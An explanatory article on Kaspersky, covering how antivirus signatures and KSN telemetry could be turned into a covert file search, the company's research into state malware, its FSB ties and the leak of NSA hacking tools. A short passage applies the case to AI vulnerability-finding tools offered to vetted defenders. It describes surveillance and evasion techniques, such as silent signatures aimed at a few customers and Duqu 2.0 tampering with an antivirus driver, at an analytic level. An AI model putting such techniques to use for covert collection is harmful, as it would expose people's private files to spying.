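# Kaspersky as defender and suspected intelligence conduit, and what the case means for access to AI vulnerability tools

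## What security software can see, and what counts as evidence against its maker

Kaspersky is a Russian company that sells antivirus software and other computer security products to households and businesses. It was founded in 1997 and is based in Moscow, according to *Kaspersky*, a profile by the independent testing laboratory AV-Comparatives. Kaspersky (2026) reported revenue of about $836 million for 2025. Its founder and chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, told a forum that roughly half of revenue now comes from abroad, compared with 80% in the best export years, as reported in Vedomosti's *Kaspersky* (2026). He is also the majority owner and lives in Russia, according to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in its *Final Determination* (2024). Kondratyeva's *Kaspersky Lab Moves Its Foreign Subsidiaries to Dubai* (2026) reported that the Swiss, French and Czech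 units had passed from a London holding company to one in Dubai. The case matters because Kaspersky's researchers have exposed some of the most advanced state hacking known, while the US government has treated the company's products as a possible channel for Russian spies. The government ordered them off federal civilian systems in 2017, through CISA's *BOD 17-01*, and banned their sale in 2024.

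### How antivirus software works

Malware is designed to hide, and a scanner with no more privileges than an ordinary application would miss much of it. Vendors therefore give antivirus software kernel-level access, which lets it read and change almost anything on the computer.

The scanner looks for signatures, which are patterns the vendor sends out to identify malicious files. A signature can be a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) or a run of words or code that appears in the malware. Patrick Wardle, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency (NSA), reverse-engineered the Mac version of Kaspersky's product in late 2017 and described his findings in Objective-See's *All Your Docs Are Belong To Us*. When he changed a document, a background program opened it, read the contents and checked them for known patterns. The product automatically downloaded new signatures,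 compressed and encrypted, from Kaspersky's servers. Some appeared to contain small programs, which the scanner loaded into memory and ran. An update can therefore change what the product searches for, and even how it searches, without changing the customer's installed version.

This design makes sense because malware writers would study readable signatures to evade them, and new malware appears far too fast for occasional releases (Kaspersky detected about half a million malicious files a day in 2025).

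Signatures cover only what the vendor has already seen. For other threats, Kaspersky uses the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), a cloud system that collects telemetry, meaning data and sometimes whole files that security software sends back to its maker, and returns verdicts. Kaspersky (2018) described the process in a white paper. When the software on a customer's computer detects something suspicious that it cannot classify, it sends information about the object to the cloud. If KSN already has a record of the object, it returns a verdict at once. Otherwise, automated systems analyse the object, and human analysts examine it if those systems cannot decide. A malicious object goes into a database that all KSN users can consult within minutes, and a harmless one goes onto a list of trusted programs. The back-end servers were then in Russia, along with the largest part of the malware research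 team. By 2024 Kaspersky was processing and storing threat data from North American users in Switzerland, though the Bureau of Industry and Security objected that staff in Russia could still reach the company's systems remotely.

How much leaves the computer depends on a setting. In the basic mode of its main business product, Kaspersky collects hashes of scanned files, the names of detected threats, the web addresses that the software looks up and some details about the software itself. Extended mode adds a great deal:

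- the computer's hardware, installed programs and running processes
- the account name behind a process, and the names and paths of the files it opened
- data from memory when something looks malicious
- packets of network traffic, and suspicious emails and web pages
- executable and non-executable files, whole or in part.

The last item matters most because a non-executable file can be an ordinary document. Administrators can turn off data sending, but version 12.5 of the product uses extended mode by default once a customer has accepted KSN. In the terms for its 2016 home products, Kaspersky also listed search queries and visited websites, and said it would disclose information to the authorities where the law required it. The company says it does not attribute KSN data to specific individuals. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed, citing the device identifiers, registration data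 and location information in Kaspersky's own licence terms.

Other vendors do much the same. AV-Comparatives' *Data transmission of consumer security products* (2023) compared 20 antivirus products using network traffic, licence terms and a questionnaire sent to each vendor. At least seven of the products, including Kaspersky's, can send the vendor documents and other non-executable files that look suspicious. Kaspersky finished in the top group overall, partly because it answered the questionnaire and allows outsiders to review its code. The testers found several products that send more data than their vendors admit, but this kind of comparison has little chance of detecting a search that a vendor aims at a few customers and takes care to hide.

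### One signature, two uses

Suppose an analyst in Moscow takes apart a piece of spyware and finds an odd phrase, perhaps a code name its developers forgot to remove. The Stuxnet malware that the United States and Israel used to attack Iran's nuclear programme, for example, had the word "myrtus" in a file path. The analyst then writes a silent signature that matches the phrase. The Intercept's *How Russian Firm Might Have Siphoned Tools From the NSA* (2017) explains that an overt signature quarantines or deletes the file and leaves the customer an alert or a log entry, while a silent one sends the file to the vendor without notifying the customer. Vendors use silent signatures to test for false alarms and collect new samples, and at least 13 of the 20 products in the AV-Comparatives study use them.

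The vendor sends out the signature with the day's update. On each machine, the scanner compares the files it opens, including documents, with the signature and sends any file containing the phrase to the vendor as telemetry. The analyst now has more samples of the spyware, some from people who didn't know they were infected.

Now change the phrase. If the analyst types in the name of a weapons programme, or the marking that the US government puts on top-secret papers, the software goes through exactly the same steps and the vendor receives a collection of state secrets. (In 2017 newspapers citing unnamed officials alleged searches of roughly this kind through Kaspersky's software. The company said it had never created a detection based on words like "top secret".)

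Wardle tested the matching step. He took an existing Kaspersky signature, written to detect documents that exploit a flaw in Microsoft software, and altered it in the computer's memory so that it matched "TS/SCI", a marking for top-secret material. Then he added the marking to a text of *Winnie the Pooh*. Kaspersky's software flagged and quarantined the document. He had disconnected the machine from the network, so he did not test the upload, and he warned readers not to conclude that any vendor had done this.

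Kaspersky (2018) replied that the experiment assumed administrator access to the computer, and that anyone with such access could search the files anyway. This is a fair answer to concerns about an outside hacker, but a much weaker one to concerns about the vendor, which already has that access and would only need to send out a new signature.

An outsider would have trouble catching a security vendor using its scanner to spy. Attackers hide malicious code in documents, so it is normal for a scanner to upload them, and malware researchers routinely search for code names. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The Intercept that a security company's job is to look for text tied to malware, and that looking for classification markings or people's names is spying. But someone monitoring the network can't tell which kind of text a signature contains,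 because Kaspersky encrypts both the signatures and the uploads. The signatures can also change daily. As Wardle pointed out, a review of the product's source code would miss them too, because they arrive separately.

The one real check on a vendor is that antivirus companies regularly reverse-engineer each other's signatures. Tait thought a vendor would be crazy to send out a signature that plainly hunted for state secrets, because a rival would find it. Dave Aitel, a former NSA analyst, thought Kaspersky could avoid detection by sending such a signature to a narrow set of customers. Kaspersky told AV-Comparatives in a questionnaire that it delivers no special updates to users with specific IDs, but this is hard for outsiders to confirm. If rivals look and find nothing, that is some evidence against a mass search of customers' files, but very little against a search aimed at a few customers.

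### Three ways to become a conduit

A vendor's access could serve a spy agency if the vendor helps willingly, the state compels it to help, or someone breaks in without its knowledge. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, named all three possibilities when it warned against Kaspersky's antivirus software in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Wardle had already asked what would be possible if an antivirus maker "wanted to, was coerced to, or was hacked", as quoted in Security Affairs' *Former NSA hacker reversed Kaspersky Lab antivirus to compose signatures*. The US Department of Homeland Security was vaguer in 2017. Its statement, carried by Federal News Network, cited the risk of Russia acting "on its own or in collaboration with Kaspersky".

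"Break-in" here covers the hacking of servers, but also employees who secretly work for an intelligence service and the interception of telemetry as it crosses Russian networks, because these have the same effect. An interceptor would still need to get past the encryption. Kaspersky itself disclosed that intruders had been in its network with malware it named Duqu 2.0, and the signs pointed to Israel. The company said in 2017 that it had detected no other third-party intrusion, but it may have missed others.

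The routes need to be considered separately because a defence against one often doesn't protect against another. An honest company can still become a conduit through compulsion or a break-in, so testimony about the integrity of Kaspersky's staff, even if accurate, bears mainly on willing help. Stronger security at the vendor keeps out intruders but doesn't protect against a lawful order. Customers usually see no sign of any of the three.

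### Four kinds of evidence

Capability evidence concerns what the product allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on it heavily in 2024, citing kernel-level access, KSN search criteria that Kaspersky can change daily, and the power to withhold updates from chosen customers. It added that scanning computers worldwide gives Kaspersky early, non-public knowledge of vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and a list of the devices that run the flawed software. Such evidence can establish that harm is possible and how bad it might be, but not that anyone did harm. It also does little to distinguish one vendor from another.

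US intelligence officials acknowledged in a 2017 memo that all antivirus software has "persistent, invasive access" to customers' data. The memo came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies. Schneier (2024) linked to a redacted copy in *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs*, and the quotation comes from a reader's transcription of the legible parts, posted underneath. In AFP's *US intel chiefs express doubts about Kaspersky security software* (2017), former CIA officer Sean Kanuck called questions about back doors naive, since many clients deliberately pay Kaspersky to monitor everything on their networks. An honest vendor and a spying one would sell products with the same capabilities, so finding those capabilities in Kaspersky's software is little evidence of which kind of vendor it is.

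What the state can order a vendor to do sets Kaspersky apart more, because it depends on which government has power over the vendor. Companies under Russian jurisdiction must assist the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency, and the Bureau of Industry and Security recorded that Kaspersky did not dispute this. According to ODNI's *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users’ Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023), the FSB can legally direct the company to hand over user data, modify its software and search customers' systems. None of this shows that the FSB ever gave such an order. Every other company in Russia has the same duty, and other governments, including the American one, have compulsory powers of their own. A vendor's statement that it has received no order is also weaker evidence than it seems, since some states may forbid vendors to reveal their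 cooperation. Some critics think the statutes hardly matter. Schmidt, a German Christian Democrat quoted in heise's *Kaspersky*, argued that no company in today's Russia can operate independently of Putin's regime.

Evidence about relationships covers people, contracts and ownership. ODNI pointed to Kaspersky's contracts with the Russian government and to the former Russian intelligence officers on its staff, including, by ODNI's account, Eugene Kaspersky. Kaspersky (2017) denied having "inappropriate ties with any government". Relationships can show that a channel exists, and sometimes a motive for using it, but not what information passed through it. Such ties are also common in the security industry. Wardle, Tait and Aitel all came to private security work from Western intelligence agencies, and few people would treat that as proof that they still report to those agencies. Ownership is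 weaker evidence than it looks, whether for or against a company. For example, setting up a holding company in Dubai does not by itself move engineers or servers out of Moscow.

Conduct evidence is evidence of what the company did, such as a captured signature, a log of a search or a message from an intelligence officer asking for a file. Only this kind can prove that a vendor served as a conduit, and even then the route may stay unclear, because the FSB could have obtained a customer's file through willing help, an order or a theft. The weight of such evidence depends on whether anyone else can examine it. In 2023 ODNI stated that former intelligence officers at Kaspersky share identifying client data with serving officers, a grave allegation, but it published nothing in support. There may be good reasons for that, since publishing an intercept can reveal how an agency got it. Tait thought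 that if the US government had such knowledge about Kaspersky, secrecy was doing it more harm than disclosure would. Readers without a security clearance have only ODNI's word for the allegation and Kaspersky's for the denial. The lack of public proof supports the denial only modestly, because such sharing would be so hard to see from outside.

By 2026 AI developers had models that could find unknown flaws in software and often exploit them. They were offering these AI vulnerability tools to vetted defenders through trusted access programmes while withholding the same abilities from the public. A foreign security vendor that applies to such a programme raises the same concern as Kaspersky, because its home government could obtain the flaws the model finds. The vendor could share them willingly or under a legal order, or the government could break into its systems.

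## How Kaspersky earned its reputation, 1997 to 2016

Eugene Kaspersky was a Soviet army officer when he began collecting computer viruses in October 1989, after one called Cascade infected his computer and made the letters tumble down the screen. Noah Shachtman told the story in a 2012 Wired profile, which Brookings republished as *Russia's Top Cyber Sleuth Foils US Spies, Helps Kremlin Pals*. In the early 1990s, a former teacher somehow got Kaspersky discharged and gave him a job. In 1997, he founded the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab with his wife Natalya and a friend, Alexey De Mont De Rique.

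The software was advanced for its day. By Shachtman's account, the company was the first to let users of security software watch malware run in a "sandbox", sealed off from the rest of the computer. Retail sales rose 177% between 2009 and 2010, to almost 4.5 million a year, nearly as much as the American rivals Symantec and McAfee combined. *Flame, Russia and the ITU* (Carr, 2012) cites an Interfax figure of $538 million for total sales in 2010. Bloomberg's 2015 profile, *The Company Securing Your Internet Has Close Ties to Russian Spies*, put 2013 revenue at $667 million, sixth among makers of security software. Technicians at the American electronics chain Best Buy liked the product, and some US government offices used it.

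Kaspersky is usually said to have had 300 million customers in 2012 and 400 million in 2015, but the 2012 figure included people who had never chosen Kaspersky, because Microsoft, Cisco and Juniper built its code into their own products. About 50 million people belonged to the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN) in 2012, a better guide to how much the company could see.

### Stuxnet and Flame

Kaspersky did not discover Stuxnet, though it later employed the researcher who did. The worm came to light in 2010 and wrecked nearly a thousand Iranian centrifuges. In *What Wired Is Not Telling You*, Eugene Kaspersky (2012) credited Symantec with one of the most comprehensive papers on Stuxnet and the first report on Duqu, a related spying tool. His own researchers spent several months studying Stuxnet's code and concluded that the same people had written both programs, using a common software base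 known as Tilded.

Kaspersky itself discovered Flame, by accident. In spring 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, asked the company to look for malware that was erasing data in Iran. According to Kaspersky Lab's *What was that Wiper thing?*, weeks of work turned up nothing with the eraser's known properties. But while searching archived reports from customers' machines, the analysts noticed an odd file name, ~DEB93D.tmp. They eventually found Flame on 417 customers' computers, 398 of them in the Middle East, including 185 in Iran. Some had been infected since 2010.

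This was a good use of telemetry. It also demonstrated the capability that worries Kaspersky's critics, since analysts in Moscow had searched material from customers around the world and found a foreign intelligence operation.

Flame could record sound through a computer's microphone, log keystrokes, take screenshots when the user opened a program such as a messenger, and collect details of nearby Bluetooth devices. Its operators could add about 20 modules, which came to almost 20 megabytes, some 20 times the size of Stuxnet. Most malware is small because small files are easier to hide, and Kaspersky Lab's *The Flame* treated hiding through large size as one of Flame's new features, along with the thoroughness of its data theft. The company estimated that Flame had thousands of victims. The operators seemed to infect a few dozen machines, study the data, remove Flame from the machines that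 didn't interest them and then infect others.

Kaspersky had "no doubt" that a state had sponsored Flame but found nothing in the code to tie it to a particular one. Three weeks later, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the Washington Post reported that the NSA, the CIA and Israel's military had developed Flame to support the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. By then, some of Flame's servers had sent infected machines a command to remove all traces of the malware.

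### Red October

Kaspersky's next big case began in October 2012, when a partner that asked to remain anonymous gave it the first malware samples. The attackers had been stealing data from embassies, ministries and research institutes since 2007. According to Kaspersky Lab's *The "Red October" Campaign*, published in January 2013, they sent each target a tailored Word or Excel file that exploited a known flaw. They had taken the exploit code from earlier attacks of apparently Chinese origin, including some on Tibetan activists, and changed only the program it delivered.

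The researchers found more than 1,000 files belonging to about 30 types of module. One type copied contacts, call history and text messages from iPhones and Nokia phones plugged into an infected PC. Another recovered deleted files from USB sticks. The malware also looked for files from Acid Cryptofiler, encryption software that European Union institutions used. Perhaps the cleverest module sat inside Adobe Reader and Microsoft Office and ran any program attached to a document with special tags. If defenders took over the control servers, the attackers could get back in by emailing such a document, which contained no exploit and would pass security checks.

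Kaspersky Lab's full report (2013) counted victims in two ways. KSN records showed more than 300 affected systems, with the most in Russia (35) and Kazakhstan (21). The company also registered six of the web domains that the malware contacted, a technique called sinkholing, and logged connections from 250 internet addresses in 39 countries, most of them in Switzerland. The difference is a reason for caution about KSN statistics, which cover only computers that run Kaspersky's software. Still, the targets in Russia included military and nuclear organisations and foreign embassies.

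Kaspersky strongly believed that the malware's authors spoke Russian, because they had used Russian programmers' slang in the code and the malware switched infected machines to a Cyrillic character set. But the company said it had no evidence of a state sponsor. Its analyst Soumenkov said the operation could "hardly be referred to as state-sponsored" because the thieves might have sold what they took, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Red October' malware found snooping on Russian state networks*.

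Months earlier, Kaspersky had needed much less evidence to conclude that a state was behind Flame. It cited Flame's complexity, its targets in certain Middle Eastern states and the fact that it did not steal money from bank accounts. Red October was comparably complex by the company's own account, and its operators sought classified and diplomatic information. Kaspersky had some grounds for extra caution, such as the second-hand exploits, but it still seems to have required more evidence to attribute an operation by Russian-speaking attackers to a state.

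### Equation Group and the hard drives

Kaspersky's researchers called one computer in the Middle East the "Magnet of Threats" because so many spying groups had infected it. It carried Regin, an elaborate espionage platform, as well as malware from Turla, a Russian-speaking group, and Careto (also known as the Mask), which Kaspersky had already documented. While studying Regin on this machine, the researchers found a module that belonged to none of the known groups. They searched for similar code and shared servers, and uncovered a family of tools. Kaspersky Lab's *Equation Group* (2015) described the makers of these tools as the most advanced attackers the company had seen, active since 2001 and perhaps since 1996.

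The group first used a small program called DoubleFantasy to confirm that a victim was of interest. If so, the operators installed a full spying platform, which on newer versions of Windows was GrayFish. GrayFish took control before Windows loaded and kept its components encrypted in the Windows registry (the system's settings database), so a scanner would find no malicious program files on the disk. The group also sometimes tampered with mail, as when some participants in a scientific conference in Houston later received a CD of the proceedings that also carried DoubleFantasy.

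Another tool, the Fanny worm of 2008, mapped networks that have no internet connection. It created a hidden area on a USB stick, saved information about the isolated computer there, and sent that information to its operators when someone plugged the stick into an infected machine that was online. The operators sent commands back the same way. Fanny used two zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't know of or hasn't fixed) before they appeared in Stuxnet. Kaspersky inferred that the groups behind Fanny and Stuxnet were the same or worked closely together.

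The most remarkable discovery was a module that rewrote the firmware of hard drives. Kaspersky Lab explained in a blog post that firmware is the program run by the chip that controls all of a drive's reading and writing, and that manufacturers sometimes issue updates for it. The Equation module abused this update mechanism. It identified a drive by serial number, then sent it a sequence of commands to install the operators' replacement firmware. Many of these commands were undocumented and specific to one manufacturer. A version apparently from 2010 could reprogram six categories of drive, and one from 2013 could reprogram twelve, including models from Western Digital, Samsung and Toshiba.

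The module also let the group's other malware read and write a hidden area of the disk. According to Kaspersky, this gave the attackers secret storage and a foothold that would survive reformatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system. Victims had little hope of noticing because, as Kaspersky researcher Costin Raiu pointed out in a discussion under the company's announcement, there is a standard way to write a drive's firmware but none to read it back. Reinstalling clean firmware didn't always help, because an update leaves some areas untouched. Raiu wanted manufacturers to sign their firmware and fit drives with a write-protect switch.

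His colleague Kamluk told Threatpost, a news site that Kaspersky funded, that the attackers would have needed a full description of each drive's firmware. He guessed that they had used stolen internal manuals. The company found only a few victims of this module, so the group probably saved it for its most valuable targets. The replacement firmware's function remained unknown.

Kaspersky counted more than 500 Equation Group victims, including governments, telecoms companies, nuclear researchers and Islamic activists, in over 30 countries. (The Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group* entry puts the number at 42 or more.) Because the malware could delete itself, the company thought the true total of victims over the years was probably in the tens of thousands.

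Goodin (2015), in *New Smoking Gun Further Ties NSA to Omnipotent "Equation Group" Hackers*, noted that Kaspersky again declined to name a government. But Kaspersky published the code words the developers had left behind, including GROK, and mentioned that GROK also appears in documents published by the German magazine Der Spiegel. Schneier (2015), in *The Equation Group's Sophisticated Hacking and Exploitation Tools*, quoted a Reuters story in which a former intelligence operative confirmed that the NSA had developed a way to hide spyware in hard drives.

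### Did Kaspersky spare Russia?

A month after the Equation Group report, Bloomberg wrote that Kaspersky had not pursued alleged Russian operations "with the same vigor" as American, Israeli and British ones. Eugene Kaspersky replied in *A practical guide to making up a sensation* (2015) with a list of the company's reports on attacks that some observers attribute to Russian spies: Red October, CloudAtlas, MiniDuke, CosmicDuke, Epic Turla, Penguin Turla, BlackEnergy 1 and 2, Agent.BTZ and TeamSpy.

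Red October is a weak entry on that list because its victims included Russian organisations, so exposing it may have suited Moscow. Cluley's *Kaspersky accused of having close ties to sauna-loving Russian spies* gives a better example. Two days before the Bloomberg article, Kaspersky published new details of Crouching Yeti, a group that had been attacking industrial, manufacturing and pharmaceutical companies since 2010. The company thought the attackers were probably Russian speakers, and Russia was not among the main target countries.

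The Sofacy case fits the accusation best. The American company FireEye calls the Sofacy group APT28, and in October 2014 it published *APT28*, a report on the group's spying. FireEye wrote that the group's operations since 2007 pointed to "a government based in Moscow" (quoted in The Moscow Times, 2014). Kaspersky had published no comparable report. Eugene Kaspersky said that FireEye had done great research, so there was no sense in repeating it, and that his experts had warned customers and were still studying the group. He added that Kaspersky had beaten FireEye to MiniDuke. His explanation is only partly convincing, because Kaspersky published its own analysis of Duqu even though Symantec had written about it first.

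The company's reluctance to name governments is harder to hold against it. FireEye said Moscow was probably responsible for APT28, while Kaspersky usually identified only the language the malware's developers spoke. But Kaspersky also didn't name the United States in its Flame and Equation Group reports. In 2017, when it was under heavy suspicion in Washington, it exposed a campaign called WhiteBear, again without naming a government. CyberScoop noted that the attackers resembled both Sofacy and Turla, which American security companies had linked to the Russian government.

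The claim that Kaspersky ignored Russian hacking is therefore wrong. Bloomberg's milder charge, that the company tried less hard, is difficult to test because outsiders can't see what a company finds but doesn't publish.

### Schooling, saunas and the FSB

Suspicion of Eugene Kaspersky usually starts with his education. At 16 he entered a five-year programme at a cryptography institute backed by the KGB, the Soviet security service. Shachtman wrote that Kaspersky graduated in 1987 and became an intelligence officer in the Soviet army, and Bloomberg wrote that he used to work for the KGB. Kaspersky denies ever working for the KGB or military intelligence. He says the institute was a mathematics school sponsored by the KGB, two ministries and the space agency, and that he was afterwards a software engineer at the Defence Ministry. He also invited suspicion by telling Shachtman that his military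 work was top secret, "so I don't remember". Where he studied in the 1980s is very weak evidence of what his company later did with customers' files.

The company's work with the FSB is more relevant, and much of it is not in dispute. Kaspersky's staff trained FSB agents in digital forensics. In 2007 agents brought computers and hard drives seized from suspected criminals to the company's headquarters, and its researchers worked on them for a month. Police arrested two virus writers, and the head of the FSB sent his thanks. Eugene Kaspersky turned to the FSB at once when kidnappers took his son in 2011. He was confident that its officers would help because they knew him as a supporter. The FSB and the Moscow police freed his son unharmed.

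Carr pointed out that Russian government tenders often specified Kaspersky products because they held FSB licences. He thought these licences were almost certainly critical to the company's future.

Eugene Kaspersky answered that every large security company helps the police. His company worked with the FBI and the US Secret Service as well as the FSB, and provided "EXPERTISE. Nothing more." He also pointed to the holding company he had registered in Britain in 2006. The comparison with American companies is reasonable for criminal cases, and Shachtman made it himself. But he added that Symantec had investigated Stuxnet, a secret operation of its own government, and that it was hard to find a case where Kaspersky had done the same to the Kremlin. Shachtman was writing before Kaspersky's research on Red October and most of its work on Turla. ODNI dates the company's alignment with Russian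 law enforcement and intelligence to "at least 2015", which is cautious, since the cooperation described to Wired was under way by 2007.

Shachtman also raised an episode from December 2011, when floods of traffic knocked independent media and an election monitor offline on the eve of Russia's parliamentary elections. Kaspersky, which sells protection against such attacks, at first said it had detected none. Andrei Soldatov, a journalist whose own site was hit, saw this as a deliberate choice to side with the Kremlin. Eugene Kaspersky replied that the company had asked possible victims to come forward and later confirmed some attacks, but that other sites had only had technical problems. The episode is at least evidence about the company's conduct, though an honest mistake would have looked much the same.

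Bloomberg's 2015 profile made the most serious allegations. Six unnamed current and former employees said that some staff used data from some of the company's customers to help FSB criminal investigations. Bloomberg also reported that since 2012 people with closer ties to the Russian military or intelligence services had often replaced departing managers, and that Eugene Kaspersky took a weekly sauna with a group that usually included intelligence officials. On the same day, The Moscow Times' *Global Cyber Security Firm Kaspersky Denies KGB Ties and Helping Russian Intelligence* (2015) broadened the employees' allegation, summarising them as saying that the company had aided Russian "spooks" with customer data, without limiting the claim to criminal cases.

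Eugene Kaspersky denied that his investigations unit had remote access to users' personal data. He said the company's chief legal officer, whose past Bloomberg had mentioned, had only done compulsory service as an 18-year-old border guard when the KGB ran the border force. His answers about the sauna were not quite consistent. He told Bloomberg of his companions that "they're friends", then wrote that any intelligence officials in the building were strangers to him. Cluley saw nothing wrong in helping criminal investigations and found no evidence of harm to customers. That is fair, but access to customer data matters because the FSB conducts espionage as well as criminal investigations. If the six employees were right, a channel set up for one of these purposes could also have been used for the other. Bloomberg published no document or log that would let readers check the employees' account.

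In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by unnamed former employees that Kaspersky had tricked rival antivirus products into flagging harmless files as malware, in order to damage competitors. Eugene Kaspersky called this "complete nonsense", The Register (2015) reported. Reuters then obtained emails that seemed to support the story, and Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails might not be genuine and that it had never run such a campaign. If true, the allegation would count seriously against the company's honesty, but it would not be evidence of ties to the Russian state.

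### The arrest of Ruslan Stoyanov

In December 2016 Russian authorities arrested Ruslan Stoyanov, Kaspersky's head of cybercrime investigations, and Sergei Mikhailov, deputy chief of the FSB's main cybercrime unit, on treason charges. Stoyanov, a former Moscow police officer, had joined Kaspersky in 2012, and the company said the charges concerned events before then (Krebs, 2017). Prosecutors alleged that he had been a go-between for Mikhailov and other groups.

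Pavel Vrublevsky, a Russian businessman, had made the accusation, which involved the American company Verisign. Verisign's iDefense unit sold cybercrime research to clients that included US intelligence services. The company denied receiving any secrets. Fortune (2017) reported that Kimberly Zenz, a former iDefense analyst who knew Stoyanov, said "nothing like the arrangement" Vrublevsky described had ever taken place. Stoyanov dictated a letter from jail accusing the Russian government of recruiting hackers and protecting them from prosecution, according to The Moscow Times' *Arrested Kaspersky Labs Cybercrimes Chief Says Russia Trades Hackers Immunity for Stolen Info* (2017). A Russian court later convicted him of treason.

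Both sides of the argument can use this case. Kaspersky's top investigator was allegedly close enough to a senior FSB officer to act as his intermediary, which supports the view that the company and the agency were entangled. Yet the state jailed him for supposedly helping Russia's adversaries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Kaspersky willingly worked for Russian intelligence. The case shows most clearly how the state could compel Kaspersky's staff to cooperate. It could imprison a senior employee over his dealings with foreigners, and colleagues who later received a request from the FSB would have had that in mind.

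## The leaked NSA files and the Israeli break-in, 2014 to 2017

The most damaging accusation against Kaspersky concerns a home computer in Maryland. Its owner wrote hacking tools for the NSA and kept some of the agency's secret files on the machine, which ran Kaspersky's antivirus software. Kaspersky admits that it received some of those files. In 2017 US officials, nearly all of them unnamed, told newspapers that Russian intelligence had got them too, with the help of Kaspersky's software.

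The owner was almost certainly Nghia Hoang Pho. His part of the story is the best documented because he pleaded guilty. He joined Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, as a developer in April 2006, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Willful Retention of National Defense Information*. Between 2010 and March 2015 he took home documents that included top-secret material. He told the court that he had wanted to work from home to earn a promotion before he retired, according to the Associated Press' *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018). A judge sentenced him to 66 months in prison. In the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*, the US attorney said that Pho had forced the NSA to "abandon important initiatives" at great cost.

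Prosecutors mentioned neither Kaspersky nor Russia in these statements. The press made the connection, for example in CyberScoop's *Former NSA employee pleads guilty to taking classified information home* and Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018). Good circumstantial evidence supports it, since Kaspersky's records point to a developer of NSA tools in the Baltimore area, and Pho lived nearby in Ellicott City.

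The NSA had known for years that Kaspersky's software might pick up its tools, yet Pho, who worked in the agency's hacking unit, ran the software at home. In February 2012 the NSA told its hackers not to put new implants on computers running the 2010 or later versions of Kaspersky's products, because those products could report to the cloud. The Intercept found the instruction in documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. A former intelligence analyst told the site that NSA operators needed a mission director's permission to break into one of those computers.

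### Israeli spies inside Kaspersky

Kaspersky Lab noticed intruders in its own systems in early spring 2015 and disclosed the breach on 10 June in *Duqu is back* (2015). The company considered the malware, called Duqu 2.0, a new version of the Duqu spying tool from 2011.

Kaspersky Lab's *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015) reconstructs the break-in. The attackers began with an employee in one of the company's smaller Asia-Pacific offices. They probably sent a malicious email, but they wiped the mailbox and browsing history, so Kaspersky couldn't be sure. The employee's computer was fully patched, so the company concluded that the attackers had used a zero-day. They then appear to have used another flaw to give an ordinary network account administrator rights.

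With administrator privileges, the attackers could install software on any machine in the network. Most machines got a small backdoor of about 500 kilobytes. Those that interested the attackers got an 18-megabyte spying platform, for which Kaspersky counted more than 100 plug-in modules. The malware ran only in memory, so a restart removed it, but the network's central server kept resending the small backdoor. As another way back in, the attackers planted drivers on some internet-facing servers that would open a hidden route into the network for anyone who sent the right text string.

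The malware also used Kaspersky's own antivirus product. It exploited a flaw in Windows to get kernel-level access, then altered one of Kaspersky's drivers in memory so that the driver skipped a check on the source of its commands. The product then treated the malware as one of its own trusted components and stopped monitoring its activity. It also protected the malware from being shut down, using a feature meant to stop criminals from disabling the antivirus.

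The intruders looked for information about Kaspersky's future products, its research on state hackers and KSN. Kaspersky Lab said in *The Mystery of Duqu 2.0* that it had found no interference with its systems and was confident that customers were safe.

Kaspersky did not name a country, but its evidence pointed to Israel. The code was so similar to the 2011 version, even in the numbers it used to log errors, that the company thought nobody could have written it without the original source code. Global Voices' *Stuxnet-Like Digital Attack on Iran Nuclear Talks May Have Come from Israel* (2015) reports that the American company Symantec independently confirmed the link between the two versions. The group behind the 2011 version had worked less on Fridays, apparently not at all on Saturdays, and in a time zone two or three hours ahead of Greenwich. Its new targets included venues for the Iran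 nuclear talks, from which Israel was excluded, and an event marking 70 years since the liberation of Auschwitz. One victim had been infected with both Duqu 2.0 and Equation Group malware, which suggested that the NSA was not behind both.

The attackers had also planted false clues, such as the nickname of a known Chinese hacker, but Kaspersky found these easy to spot. Two years later, Eugene Kaspersky was less guarded and told an Israeli newspaper that the intruders "wrote from right to left" and had offices north of Tel Aviv, according to *Israel Exposed Russian Hack into U.S. Intelligence, the New York Times Reports* (Kahan, 2017).

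### What the newspapers reported

The Wall Street Journal first reported the theft of the files on 5 October 2017, about three weeks after the US government had ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. emptywheel's *Kaspersky and the Third Major Breach of NSA's Hacking Tools* (2017) reproduces the main passage. Several unnamed people told the Journal that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen details of how the United States breaks into foreign networks and defends against cyberattacks. The hackers appeared to have targeted the man who had the files after identifying them through his Kaspersky software. The Journal called him a contractor, but the Washington Post reported that he was an employee of the NSA's hacking unit (Volz and Menn, 2017, *Russian hackers stole U.S. cyber secrets from NSA*).

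On 10 October the New York Times reported Israel's role, in a story carried by the Anchorage Daily News as *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017). Unnamed current and former officials said that Israeli intelligence officers inside Kaspersky's network had watched in real time as Russian government hackers used the company's software to search computers around the world for the code names of US intelligence programmes. The hackers sent what they found to Russian intelligence. Israel gave the NSA screenshots and other documentation. The Times said it wasn't clear whether Eugene Kaspersky or his employees had been complicit.

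The Washington Post gave a different account, which the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *Israel tipped off the NSA* (2017). The Post's unnamed sources said the Israelis had found NSA hacking tools on Kaspersky's network and warned the agency, which then established that the Russian government had the tools.

An antivirus company that detects new malware and uploads a copy will have hacking tools on its network, so the discovery described in the Post could have an innocent cause. An innocent explanation is much harder to find for Russian government hackers searching customers' computers for American code names. But The Intercept pointed out that the stories didn't explain how the Israelis could tell Russian hackers from Kaspersky's own analysts, who search for code names as part of their job. The newspapers did not publish the screenshots.

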